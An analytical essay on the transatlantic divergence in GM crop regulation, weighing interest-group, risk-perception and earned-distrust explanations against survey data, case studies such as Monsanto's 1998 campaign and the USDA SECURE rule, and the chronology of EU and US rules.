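Interest groups probably did more than public opinion to cause the transatlantic trade dispute over GM crops. In May 2003 the United States took its complaint about the EU's moratorium to the World Trade Organization. *Seeds, food and trade wars* (2004) compared opinion polls from both sides of the Atlantic and found some differences in attitudes to biotechnology, but called any claim that the case resulted directly from public opinion "tenuous". The groups with a stake in the outcome each argued that the public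 agreed with them.

Bernauer's figures fit this view. European restrictions on GM crops probably cost the EU as a whole more than they cost the United States. But the American losses, several hundred million dollars a year, fell on biotech firms and exporting farmers, who had the money and motive to press their government to act, while ordinary Americans had little reason to care.

Bernauer expected the EU to win the case, but it lost in 2006. He was right that a ruling would not settle the dispute, because several countries kept their national bans and the Commission failed to get them lifted. The polling result concerns only the decision to sue. Even if European opinion had little to do with the lawsuit, it could still have been a main cause of the rules that provoked it.

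### Where the view still depends on public outrage

Bernauer and Meins's explanation depends on public outrage. Without it, European campaigners would have been as weak as American ones, supermarkets would have had nothing to fear, and no government would have begun the step-by-step tightening of rules. Bernauer even says that relatively positive public attitudes and weak campaigns were "primarily responsible" for lax American rules, and that centralised decision-making was an additional barrier to stricter ones.

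Proponents of this view argue that outrage helps people organise, but that what they achieve depends on whether producers stay united and how many opportunities the political system gives them to influence decisions. The same level of distrust could therefore lead to strict rules in one place and have little effect in another. Congress was able to choose Yucca Mountain for nuclear waste over Nevadans' objections partly because the state had so few votes.

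This explanation is reasonable, but comparing the EU with the United States can't confirm it. Europe had more outrage, divided producers and more openings for opponents at the same time, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of three causes. American polls on labelling help a little, since they found wide public support for years before any national law passed. Stephan argues that institutions explain why rules persist better than they explain why European rules changed so quickly in the late 1990s, and he thinks that change could not have happened without public pressure.

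Campaigners probably strengthened a hostility to GM crops that already existed in Europe. Greenpeace had fifteen people working full time against the crops in the late 1990s, and European opposition grew between 1996 and 1999, when campaigning was most intense. But in surveys from before the late 1990s, a sizeable majority of Europeans already considered agricultural biotechnology harmful. Collective action theory does little to explain where this hostility came from or whether the risks justified it.

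## The view that the public misjudged the risks

People who think the public misjudged the risks trace the hostility to fear, which they blame largely on campaigners and journalists.

People who hold this view can cite expert opinion or safety data on all three technologies. In 2000 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the safety of the GM foods then on sale and found nothing inherently dangerous in moving genes between species. Americans were already eating GM ingredients in a large share of their groceries, and nobody has since traced an illness to the altered genes in an approved crop. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) reported in *The Nevada Initiative* that most scientists thought the risks of a nuclear waste repository were acceptably small, while the public thought they were great. Vaccines cause some serious reactions, but a severe allergic reaction follows only about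 one dose in a million.

British newspapers called GM foods "Frankenstein foods", and food writers accused the industry of carrying out a genetic experiment on the public. Vaccine scares led some parents to refuse vaccines that were much safer than the diseases they prevent.

On this view, the remedy is better information from sources people trust. Experts would publish accurate risk estimates, disclose their methods, and compare the risks with those of activities that people accept without worrying. Governments would restrict a product only on evidence of danger, even if voters were frightened. When Europeans wanted GM crops kept apart from conventional ones, the US agriculture secretary, Dan Glickman, replied that "sound science must trump passion".

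### Why people fear some small risks

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or how controllable they seemed. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, explains that most of the variation came down to two dimensions:

- **Dread.** People dread a hazard that seems uncontrollable, catastrophic or deadly, or whose risks fall on people who don't get the benefits.
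- **Unknown.** A hazard scores high here if it is new or invisible, if scientists seem not to understand it, or if the harm might take years to appear.

Nuclear power had one of the highest dread scores. By 1985, more than a decade before GM soya reached European shops, Slovic had also found that DNA technology scored high on "unknown" and moderately high on dread.

People also wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more. Experts' risk ratings mostly followed the number of deaths they expected each year. American students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

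*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) added a social explanation for why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern. News coverage and campaigns can make people more worried about a small hazard, and their concern can have large economic and political effects of its own.

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by how much they like or dislike it. People usually rate riskier activities as less beneficial. In reality, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, because governments tend to ban very risky activities with few benefits. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that both ratings come from a single feeling.

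To test this, they asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Some students had about five seconds for each rating, which left them little time to weigh pros and cons. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. This difference fits the theory but was only borderline significant. In a second experiment, they gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, and their ratings of the other changed too.

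Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people, using nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The pattern mostly held. For example, people who read that a technology was riskier thought it less beneficial, but reading that it had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't show that feelings cause the shift, since people might be reasoning to an overall judgment.

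If the theory is right, a newspaper headline could make a shopper dislike GM soya and then see it as dangerous and useless. Facts about safety would have to overcome that dislike before they could change the shopper's estimate of the danger.

### Whether people rejected GM food because of the risks

The recommended remedy assumes that the public and the experts agree on the benefits of GM food and differ only about the risks. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) doubted this after holding group discussions in ten European countries. Participants asked why anyone would alter food that was already good and plentiful, but they were generally positive about medical uses of the same science.

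Gaskell and colleagues then analysed a 1999 survey that asked people in 17 European countries whether GM food would "bring benefits to many people", whether it posed "no risk to future generations" and, separately, whether it should be encouraged.

| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Share of that group who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, no benefit | 62% | 17% |
| Risky and beneficial | 18% | 52% |
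| Beneficial, not risky | 14% | 81% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |

These percentages leave out people who were neutral or answered "don't know", so they exaggerate how many Europeans had firm opinions.

Among people who saw no benefit in GM food, those who saw no risk were only 10 points more likely to support it than those who saw a risk. Among people who saw a risk, support was 35 points higher for those who also saw a benefit. A seed company would therefore probably have gained more by selling a product that shoppers found useful than by convincing them that existing products were safe, although a comparison between different people can't prove that any of them would change their minds.

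Gaskell and colleagues also found that perceived risk affected support less among people who saw no benefit. Predicted support differed between those who perceived the least and the most risk by about 0.7 points among people who strongly agreed that GM food was beneficial, and by about 0.3 among people who saw no benefit. They suggest that many people reject a new product with no advantage before weighing its risks. The difference in the effect of risk remained after controlling for trust, knowledge, education and gender, but including it barely improved the model's predictions of support (R² rose from 0.270 to 0.273).

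The affect heuristic could be used to defend the misjudged-risk view here. If fear makes people deny a technology's benefits, many of the 62% may have thought little of GM food because they already feared it. Gaskell and colleagues accept this possibility but compare GM food with mobile phones, whose use grew every year despite frequent reports that they might damage the brain. Phone owners could see the benefits, while the GM crops on sale mostly benefited farmers. The comparison suggests that alarm has less effect on products people find useful, but it doesn't show how much alarm contributed to the low opinion of GM food. Phone buyers also had a choice, while shoppers often couldn't tell which foods were GM.

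### Whether information changes people's minds

In the 1999 survey, knowledge of biology made some difference to how people saw the risks. Respondents took a ten-question quiz, which included the false statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes. With each additional correct answer, the odds that someone saw only risk, rather than both risk and benefit, were about 12% lower.

Durant and Legge (2005), in *Public Opinion, Risk Perceptions, and Genetically Modified Food Regulatory Policy*, used a 1999 European survey to test whether people who understand the science better are less wary of GM food. They concluded that science-based campaigns might be less effective than their supporters expected, and might even backfire. Because support for GM food seemed to depend on trust in government, they recommended stressing that regulators were able and willing to protect the public. They inferred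 this from a single survey and did not test a campaign.

*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) describes an experiment with 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The researchers recorded each person's attitude to GM food, then handed out material attributed to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government body. Participants then evaluated a GM beer or yoghurt. The information had little effect on their attitudes, whatever its supposed source. People's existing attitudes to GM food determined how much they trusted the source, which seriously weakens the advice to use credible messengers.

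*Communicating about the risks and benefits of genetically modified foods*, a 2000 working paper by Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues, reported results from the same four countries that were worse for the industry. Information reduced acceptance, apparently by reminding people of opinions they already held. Frewer and colleagues warn that the results probably apply only where people have already made up their minds. Information might work better on a public that has heard little about a technology.

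Legge and Durant (2010), in *Public Opinion, Risk Assessment, and Biotechnology*, analysed a 2005 European survey and found that people judged GM food less emotionally than supporters of the technology claimed, and that they still hoped objective science could settle the argument.

### Monsanto's 1998 advertising campaign

In the summer of 1998 Monsanto spent about £1 million on advertisements in the British press, and it also advertised in France. edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops* reports that the company wanted to win over the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society. The advertisements were mostly text. One called food biotechnology "a matter of opinions", according to *Selling a Revolution* (Holder, 1999), a talk by a campaigner against the company.

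The share of Britons opposed to GM ingredients in food rose from 44% before Monsanto's advertising campaign to 51% afterwards, according to Arthur's *It's hard to swallow* (1998) in *The Independent*. The share of French consumers who said they would not buy GM food also rose, though by less. Monsanto's president conceded in March 1999 that the campaign had backfired, according to Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto admits GM promotion failed* (1999). That August, Monsanto (1999) apologised to anyone its advertisements had misled, after the British advertising regulator upheld four complaints about them.

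However, a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the campaign caused the rise, because nobody knows how opinion would have changed without it. British opinion was already becoming more negative. Greenberg Research had been polling the public for Monsanto, and Greenpeace obtained the results. BioWorld reports that the share of people with a negative view of the term "genetic modification" rose from 36% in October 1997 to 44% in May 1998, just before the campaign, and to 50% in September.

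The rise was about 1.1 points a month before the campaign and 1.5 points afterwards. If the earlier trend had continued, the September figure would have been between 48% and 49%. On this measure the campaign could explain only one or two points of the rise, less than the usual sampling error in a poll of a thousand people.

Several other things happened at about the same time:

- Prince Charles attacked GM food in *The Daily Telegraph* in June, as the campaign was getting under way. Monbiot (1998), in *Counter Spun*, wrote the next day that almost every British news outlet was now taking the dangers seriously.
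- British supermarkets began labelling foods that might contain GM soya, so more shoppers learned that they were already eating it.
- Britons were still angry about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Officials had told them that British beef was safe, and in 1996 the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. Greenberg's report said the crisis had damaged confidence in scientists, the government and regulators.

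Companies also tend to advertise when opinion is turning against them. Marketing Week's *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public* gives hostile press coverage as one reason Monsanto hired an advertising agency. Advertising and falling support would then go together even if the advertising had no effect. Monsanto could have learned more by advertising in only some regions.

The campaign may have persuaded its intended readers. Greenberg found growing support for GM food among members of parliament, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite", although the same objection applies to crediting the advertisements for this support.

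In focus groups held before the polling, telling people that British food safety agencies had approved a seed made them less supportive. This is stronger evidence against the view that the public misjudged the risks, because if official approval makes people more suspicious, better information from officials won't help much. But focus groups are small, and Britain had just been through the BSE crisis.

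Switzerland is a more encouraging example for people who want scientists to make the case for a technology. In June 1998 Swiss voters rejected strict limits on genetic engineering by about two to one. Holder reports that companies stayed in the background while scientists, including Nobel Prize winners, campaigned alongside patient groups. The campaign focused on medicine and jobs, so voters may have responded to the benefits as much as to the people campaigning.

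### Why the public could still have been wrong

Evidence that persuasion campaigns fail is a reason to doubt the proposed remedy, but it does not show that the public estimated the risks correctly. People can hold a mistaken belief firmly, and whether GM maize harms the people who eat it depends on biology, regardless of how they respond to a campaign.

Gaskell's results are harder to dismiss in this way, because many opponents of GM food may not have relied on a risk estimate. It is sensible to refuse even a small or uncertain risk if you get nothing in return. That is a good reason to avoid GM food or want it labelled, but a much weaker reason to stop approving GM crops for farmers who would benefit from them. To justify a general halt, opponents need to show that the crops might harm people who don't choose them, for example by spreading genes to wild plants. The National Academy panel's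 assessment was broadly favourable, but it took that possibility seriously and recommended closer oversight of virus-resistant crops. It also suggested long-term studies of GM food.

Some disagreements between the public and experts are also about values rather than facts. Slovic thought that lay people sometimes lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that includes things a count of deaths omits, such as who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. A Nevadan who objects to storing other states' nuclear waste could accept the scientists' estimate of the danger and still think the arrangement unfair.

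Expert estimates also assume that people will run a facility properly. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans, whose willingness to accept the repository depended especially on how serious a risk they thought it posed to future generations and how far they trusted the Department of Energy to manage it safely. Whether Nevadans overestimated the danger depends partly on the geology of Yucca Mountain and partly on whether the department deserved their trust. Those who think the distrust was earned focus mainly on the second question.

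## The view that the distrust was earned

People who think the distrust was earned argue that it is sensible to judge a technology by the records of the companies that sell it and the officials who approve it. Shoppers who cannot test GM maize can still learn whether the company selling it has misled anyone, or whether the officials who approved it have been badly wrong before. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999), a briefing on British research, reports that people who feel unable to assess a risk tend to judge whoever creates or regulates it.

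O'Neill (2013) argues in *How to trust intelligently* that sensible people want to trust those who are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand and to mistrust the others, not simply to trust more. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill points out that the clients of Bernard Madoff, the American financier who stole their savings, trusted too much. By this standard, low trust in a regulator is a problem only if the regulator deserves more trust.

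### How official assurances lose their value

The argument has four steps:

1. Officials ask experts a narrow question, usually whether one product will cause a known kind of harm.
2. The experts find no evidence of harm. Officials tell the public that the product is safe and say little about what nobody knows yet.
3. People remember an earlier product that officials called safe and that turned out to be dangerous.
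4. They discount the new assurance, even if the product really is safe this time.

British regulators in the 1990s assessed GM crops one product at a time. No committee considered whether anyone needed the crops, or how the effects of several might add up. Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer asked twelve leading figures from all sides of the British debate how they would judge GM crops against the alternatives. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme reports that the twelve came up with 117 criteria, and that the official evaluation did not cover any participant's full list, including the lists of those who favoured the crops.

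The sociologist Brian Wynne found a clear case of experts losing trust through their own mistakes. He studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated their land in 1986. According to Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust*, government scientists wrongly predicted how the contamination would develop, which cost the farmers a great deal of money. The scientists also made elementary errors in their experiments because they didn't understand how sheep behave. The farmers could see these errors for themselves, which is more direct evidence than most people who distrust a technology's developers have.

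### What people in five countries said about GM food

The best evidence for the whole argument comes from *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), which reports on 55 focus groups held in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom in 1998 and 1999. Participants knew little about genetics and admitted it. Their objections came mostly from what they had seen of companies and officials. They described the handling of mad cow disease as typical of how institutions deal with risk. They expected regulators to insist that a product was safe, to act only when a scandal forced them to, and to enforce the rules badly.

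When the researchers showed the groups a typical safety statement from a regulator, participants consistently objected to the phrase "there is no scientific evidence" of harm, because failing to find harm does not prove there is none. They didn't demand zero risk, and were fairly comfortable with medicines, whose leaflets list side effects and whose users can report new ones. GM food came with no such warning, and without labels nobody could have traced an illness to it. Participants assumed that a new technology would have some unforeseen effects, which is probably why, like the people in Gaskell's group discussions, they wanted a good reason to accept it.

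Some of their questions were also good science. They asked whether maize that kills pests would harm other insects, and how soon the pests would become resistant, even in countries where the media had not yet raised these issues. Early official assessments had left out some such questions, including harm to other insects, and experts took them up only after the controversy began. Ordinary people had noticed real gaps in the official assessments, which is probably the strongest evidence that the distrust was earned.

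Focus groups show how people reason but not how many people think the same way. All 55 groups followed the same plan, and the researchers shared similar assumptions, which might explain why the groups sounded so alike. Marris and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it. As with the surveys, the dislike of GM food may have come before the distrust.

Spanish participants raised much the same doubts as British ones, yet Spain went on to grow most of the EU's GM maize. This fits the interests-and-institutions view better than the view that distrust causes strict rules.

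### Why Americans accepted similar assurances

Jasanoff (2008), in *Trading Uncertainties*, explains national differences partly by "civic epistemology", a country's unwritten assumptions about how the state should justify its claims. Americans expect experts to face open challenge, as witnesses do in court, and respect scientific credentials. Leading molecular biologists described genetic engineering as precise and predictable, and US agencies decided to regulate its products rather than the process. The British prefer evidence that ordinary people can see for themselves, presented by experts with a record of public service. Germans expect an official committee to include every important point of view.

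In her account, people trusted the state's judgement when it dealt with uncertainty in the way they were used to. A regulator could do that and still overlook a risk. The United States kept its approach after several episodes in which GM varieties contaminated other crops at enormous cost, although these eventually led to stricter controls. Some American trust may therefore have been no better founded than the European distrust that critics called irrational.

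Jasanoff also thinks people want to know who will help them if a technology harms them, which they can't learn from an assurance of safety.

### Five conditions for a regulator that deserves trust

The philosopher Clark Wolf turned the idea of earned trust into a standard for judging regulators. In 2022, Wolf, in *Public Trust and Biotech Innovation*, proposed five conditions that a regulator must meet:

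1. It manages risks effectively and fairly. Benefits that exceed the costs are not enough if rich people get the benefits and poor people bear the risks.
2. It bases its rules on science, so that riskier products get more oversight. It also admits that deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement.
3. It tells the truth, in language that people can understand.
4. It makes decisions that outsiders can review.
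5. It responds to what the public and the industry tell it, without simply regulating whatever people fear or whatever companies want.

He applied them to the SECURE rule, which the US Department of Agriculture adopted in 2020. Since 1987 the department had regulated a GM plant as a possible pest if its developer had used a pest to make it. Most early developers had used one, a soil bacterium that causes plant disease, to carry in the new genes. Wolf considers this a poor reason for oversight, since the finished plant is no more likely to become a pest than any other.

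The SECURE rule was based on the plant instead. It exempted plants with a single deletion in their DNA, a single changed DNA "letter", or added DNA from the plant's own gene pool. It also exempted plants whose new trait worked in the same way as one the department had already reviewed. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, without telling the department. Officials expected that only about 1% of engineered plants might need more than an initial review.

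Wolf does not accuse the department of lying, but he finds fault with the rule on the other four conditions:

- **Transparency.** Nobody outside the company could review a decision that the company made privately about its own product.
- **Responsiveness.** The public had no chance to comment on exempt plants, which Wolf thinks may have favoured the industry too much.
- **Science.** The number of changes to a plant's DNA is a poor guide to its risk. One deletion can alter how a cell reads the rest of a gene and transform the plant, while several changes may have no visible effect. The risk also depends on where people grow it. Cotton that escaped from a trial in Minnesota would probably die.
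- **Managing risk.** Gene editing lets developers produce new plants much faster, so the total risk can rise even if each plant is very safe. Suppose that one new plant in 10,000 is dangerous. The chance of at least one dangerous plant is about 1% among 100 new plants and 39% among 5,000. The rule did nothing to adjust for this.

Wolf presumes that even the total risk is acceptably low, and he does not call for stricter rules. He wants oversight to match the risk, and he suggests that the department offer voluntary safety testing before sale. He also criticises the EU for placing a heavy burden on a fairly safe technology and discouraging farmers in poor countries from using it. So a person can think that distrust of a regulator is reasonable and still oppose a halt to approvals.

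His points about transparency and responsiveness are more convincing than his points about risk. He gives no example of an exempt plant that became a pest. Conventional breeders can produce many of the same genetic changes, so if oversight should depend on a plant's traits, some conventional crops would presumably need more of it too.

The department's record may be a better reason for distrust. *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (2024), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. In 2008 the department proposed checking whether GM plants might become weeds as well as pests. It received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. In January 2017 it proposed the checks again, saying that looking only at pest risk was "not sufficient". It dropped that proposal within the year, then left the checks out of the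 2020 rule, saying its existing weed rules worked well. Agencies can change their minds for good reasons, but anyone who had followed this history had cause to doubt that last assurance.

In December 2024 the court struck down the SECURE rule, in a case that farming, food safety and environmental groups had brought. The department went back to its earlier rules (Congressional Research Service, 2026), including the reliance on pests that Wolf had thought even worse. In May 2026 it asked for ideas for a replacement. The department said its reviews had not found that engineered plants pose distinct risks, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports.

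### When distrust is not earned

Participants in the European focus groups expected institutions to keep behaving badly until someone proved otherwise. That is reasonable as long as they would recognise the proof. People who treat every reassurance as another cover-up would never recognise it, so their distrust can outlast the behaviour that caused it.

People can also blame the wrong actor. Monsanto had nothing to do with mad cow disease, and a government's failure to control one risk is only weak evidence about a foreign seed company. Defenders of the earned-distrust view can reply that people in each country drew on many local scandals, and that GM food companies had records of their own. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme blames Monsanto for the mixing of GM and conventional soya, which made it almost impossible for shoppers to avoid GM ingredients. The supermarket chain Tesco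 said "may contain" labels would reduce customers' choice, and shortly afterwards the food industry announced such labels to help customers choose. These are fair reasons to doubt those two companies, but not to doubt every plant scientist.

Campaign groups can also encourage distrust for their own purposes, since alarm brings in members and donations. Participants in the focus groups knew this and expected environmental groups to exaggerate, but were glad that someone was asking difficult questions. Similar doubts appeared in countries where the public debate was less intense, which is further evidence that campaigners did not create them.

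Campaigners and other people with strong views can still make distrust look more common than it is. In 2003 the British government funded a national debate called *GM Nation?*, whose organisers reported that mistrust of government was widespread and that attitudes hardened as the debate went on. But the participants chose to take part, and an official evaluation concluded that the debate had probably overstated opposition, according to Taylor-Gooby.

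### A test for earned distrust

If people distrust an institution because of how it behaves, their distrust should fall when its behaviour improves, but not when only its advertising does. Suppose people appear to distrust a regulator because it keeps safety data secret. The regulator could publish the data, and researchers could then compare people who know about the change with similar people who don't. If the first group is no less distrustful after several years, secrecy probably wasn't the reason, or the distrust has become a habit. Wolf proposes a similar test, in which people who come to understand a good regulator better should trust it more.

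The test shows whether distrust responds to evidence now, but not whether it was reasonable to begin with. It also takes a long time, because Marris and colleagues think institutions would have to behave well consistently, over a long period and in many fields, to regain trust. Higher trust scores can also be misleading. Taylor-Gooby found that among working-class and less educated people in Britain, those who were more sceptical of the government over GM food also tended to report more trust in it. He suggests they felt they had no choice but to rely on it.

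Britain shows how hard the test is to apply. The government created a new food safety agency in 2000, after the mad cow crisis, yet mistrust was still widespread in the 2003 debate. The distrust may have outlasted its cause. But the government had openly supported GM crops before it asked for the public's opinion, and in a survey from around that time about 70% of people said governments did not listen to the results of consultations. If that was why people distrusted the government, the new agency had not addressed the cause.

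## Did distrust come before strict rules? Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

If distrust of seed companies led European governments to restrict GM crops, the distrust must have come before the restrictions, though that order alone wouldn't prove that it caused them.

Distrust may have come before some of Europe's strict rules and after others. The European Community passed a demanding law in 1990, its member states stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, and the EU adopted strict labelling rules in 2003. Mad cow disease, the usual explanation for European distrust, became a scandal in 1996, so it could have caused the halt in approvals and the labelling rules but not the 1990 law.

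### How the United States settled its rules before anyone sold GM food

American scientists and officials were cautious at first. In 1974 leading scientists called for a temporary halt to some genetic engineering research, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, set safety rules for federally funded experiments. Those rules mattered less as private companies did more of the research, and scientists became less supportive of strict controls once they saw the commercial potential.

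By the mid-1980s, US agencies disagreed about how to regulate genetic engineering. The White House science office, the Department of Agriculture and the FDA thought officials should look only at the finished product, while the EPA wanted new procedures for assessing anything made by genetic engineering. In 1984 the White House set up a working group, which met in private. In 1986 it published the Coordinated Framework, which divided the work among the Department of Agriculture, the FDA and the EPA under existing laws. Regulators would ask much the same questions about a genetically modified tomato as about any other new tomato.

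Public trust in seed companies can't explain this decision, because nobody was selling GM food yet, Congress showed little interest, and the public couldn't attend the meetings.

The FDA applied the new approach to a food in 1994, when it judged that Calgene's longer-lasting tomato, the Flavr Savr, was as safe as an ordinary one. After that, a GM food did not need a full scientific review just because it was genetically modified, and it needed a label only if the food itself raised a safety problem. In 1997 the Department of Agriculture simplified its procedure, so that developers only had to notify it of most field tests and shipments. The EPA proposed stricter rules for pest-resistant plants, but they stalled when agricultural scientists and their supporters in Congress protested.

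As GM crops spread in the late 1990s, most Americans neither trusted nor distrusted the makers of GM food, because they didn't know they were eating it. The American area planted with GM crops grew fifteenfold between 1996 and 1998. Worldwide, it rose from about 4 million acres in 1996 to more than 100 million in 2000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight*. By late 1999, about 60% of the food in American grocery stores contained GM ingredients. Yet in August of that year, only 33% of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food, and fewer than 3% knew that soybeans were among the engineered crops.

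### Why Europe had a strict law by 1990

European and American officials broadly agreed on how to assess GM organisms until the late 1980s, according to *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany* (Ely, Friedrich and colleagues, 2022). Their approaches diverged when Europeans decided that the use of genetic engineering should itself trigger a review, whatever the resulting plant's traits. Specialists call the European approach process-based regulation and the American approach product-based.

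In the early 1980s the European Commission had leaned towards the American view, which scientists, the industry and several governments supported. Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, describes how that changed:

1. Denmark and Germany started to write their own laws on biotechnology.
2. Differing national rules threatened the single market that the member states had promised to create, so the Community needed a common law.
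3. The Commission's environment department took responsibility for drafting it. Green parties and environmental groups had allies there, in the European Parliament, and in the governments of Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands.
4. Biotechnology companies opposed a special law for GM organisms but were too weak and badly organised to prevent it.

The European Parliament had wanted to go further. It argued in a 1987 report that scientists had no reliable way to assess the medium- and long-term effects of releasing GM organisms. A proposal to ban the sale of some GM products for five years failed by one vote.

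Under the resulting law, Directive 90/220, a company had to submit a risk assessment for each GM organism before releasing it. Other member states could object to a product's approval. Even after the Community approved a product, a country with good reason to think it dangerous could provisionally ban it.

Some evidence suggests that distrust came before this law. The environment department argued that the public mistrusted genetic engineering and that common rules would help European companies succeed. But the department's officials wanted the law, and they described mistrust of the technique, not of the companies that used it. The Commission's regular surveys on biotechnology began only in 1991, so no comparable Europe-wide figures exist from before the law.

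Denmark was among the first countries to act, even though cross-country data show that Danes have little general distrust. This counts against the view that distrust led to strict rules, unless Danes distrusted seed companies in particular.

National governments used their right to object well before the mad cow scandal. In 1994 British officials recommended approving a GM oilseed rape from a British company. Denmark, Austria and Norway opposed selling it across Europe, citing their own research on contamination of local plants. A qualified majority of governments supported approval in February 1995, but disputes over labelling delayed it until mid-1997, when the company agreed to label the product voluntarily.

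At the same time, the Commission was trying to make the system easier for industry. It began to streamline approvals in 1993 and 1994. In 1997 a new regulation let companies skip a risk assessment for any GM food they could scientifically justify as "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. As Skogstad points out, this moved Europe towards American principles, although the regulation also introduced labels.

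### What changed between 1996 and 1999

British cattle began to develop mad cow disease (BSE) in the 1980s, and the European Commission accepted the British agriculture ministry's assurances that the disease posed no danger to people. The Commission's advice came from a veterinary committee that had a British chairman and largely shared the ministry's views. In March 1996 the British government withdrew those assurances and announced that BSE had probably caused ten cases of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. By early 2001 about 90 people had fallen ill, nearly all of them in Britain.

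The Commission approved a GM soybean for import in April 1996, a month after the British announcement. American exporters shipped the first harvest that autumn. Only about 2% of the US crop was GM, but exporters mixed it, unlabelled, with the rest. More than half of processed foods contain soya. European retailers asked the Americans to keep the two kinds apart, and Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes unless the supplier could guarantee that it contained no GM soya.

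Early in 1997 the Commission also approved a GM maize, although France was the only country that wanted to authorise it. The approval was legal, and a committee of scientists had concluded that the maize posed no risk. Other experts disagreed publicly, and campaigners used the disagreement to support their case. Austria, Luxembourg, Italy and France later banned products that the EU had approved.

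Britain, which had nearly all the human cases of the disease, was not one of the four. Austria banned GM maize in 1997 but did not find its first case of BSE until 2001. If the scandal had led to the bans mainly by making people distrust their own officials, the bans should have started in Britain. It may have contributed more indirectly, by discrediting the Commission's scientific advisers across Europe, since the Commission had said British beef was safe and was now saying the same about GM maize.

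French experience also suggests that distrust of officials was not enough to bring about strict rules. In the early 1990s the French learned that officials had failed to keep HIV-contaminated blood from people with haemophilia, and more than 300 deaths were linked to those failures. The French government still remained one of Europe's strongest supporters of GM crops until the mid-1990s. Its position began to change after the 1997 election, when the Green Party joined the government and took the environment ministry.

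Retailers acted before ministers did. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, said it would remove GM soya from its own products. Sainsbury's and other supermarkets followed. British press coverage was most alarming during ten days in February 1999, according to *GM Foods* (Birks, 2000), a trade-press report on an industry conference.

Joyce Nettleton (1999), in an opinion piece defending GM food, pointed out that Sainsbury's had sold a clearly labelled GM tomato paste briskly before it gave up all GM foods. Poor sales alone therefore do not explain the supermarkets' decisions. She concluded that campaigners had never really wanted labels. The sales could equally mean that British shoppers would accept a GM food when they could see what it was and choose it, which the soya shipments had not allowed.

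The EU approved no new GM crops after October 1998, so the press alarm of February 1999 came too late to have stopped approvals. It may have helped make the halt official in June 1999, when a group of environment ministers announced that they would approve nothing more until the EU had reformed Directive 90/220.

Distrust of officials and their scientists therefore came before the halt, as it must have if it caused the halt. Distrust of the companies is harder to date. The Commission's decision to overrule most member states was another grievance, one that governments might have had even if their voters had trusted Monsanto completely.

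### Opinion surveys compared with the dates

In 1995 researchers asked consumers in several countries whether they considered genetic engineering a serious health hazard. In another survey a few years later, researchers asked whether genetic modification was a serious risk in food.

| Country | "Serious health hazard", 1995 | "Serious risk" in food, late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85% | 65% |
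| Austria | 60% | 69% |
| Germany | 57% | 50% |
| Netherlands | 48% | no figure |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 39% |
| France | 38% | no figure |
| United States | 21% | 14% |

Europeans were clearly more worried than Americans before the mad cow scandal and before GM soya reached their shops. But by 1995, Europe's process-based law was already five years old. Swedes and Austrians were the most worried, but their countries joined the EU in 1995 and so had no vote on the 1990 law. Both countries did have votes when the EU stopped approving crops, and Austria made full use of its position.

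Most Europeans already thought agricultural biotechnology was harmful before the food scandals, and Stephan cites a 1994 publication reporting that 85% of Europeans wanted stricter rules. Hostility therefore came before the halt, but this evidence doesn't establish that it came before the 1990 law.

Worry did not obviously increase as approvals stopped. Across the four European countries with figures from both surveys, the simple average share of people who saw a serious danger fell from 60% to 56%. The questions differed, so a change this small means little, but it gives no sign of a sudden loss of confidence. In Britain this share stayed at 39%, but the proportion strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29% in 1996 to 40% in 1998. Strong opposition is harder for a government to ignore than mild dislike, especially when people start writing letters and changing supermarkets.

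Stephan calls the BSE crisis a catalyst rather than a trigger. In his view, Europeans had felt since the 1980s that something was wrong with modern farming and saw GM crops as a more extreme version of it. This explanation fits the opinion data better than the idea that BSE turned a trusting public against GM food.

None of these surveys measured distrust of developers directly. Someone can think GM food is dangerous and still believe its makers are honest but mistaken. Using the surveys to work out when distrust began therefore assumes that fear of the product and suspicion of its makers rose together.

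### American doubts that did not lead to strict rules

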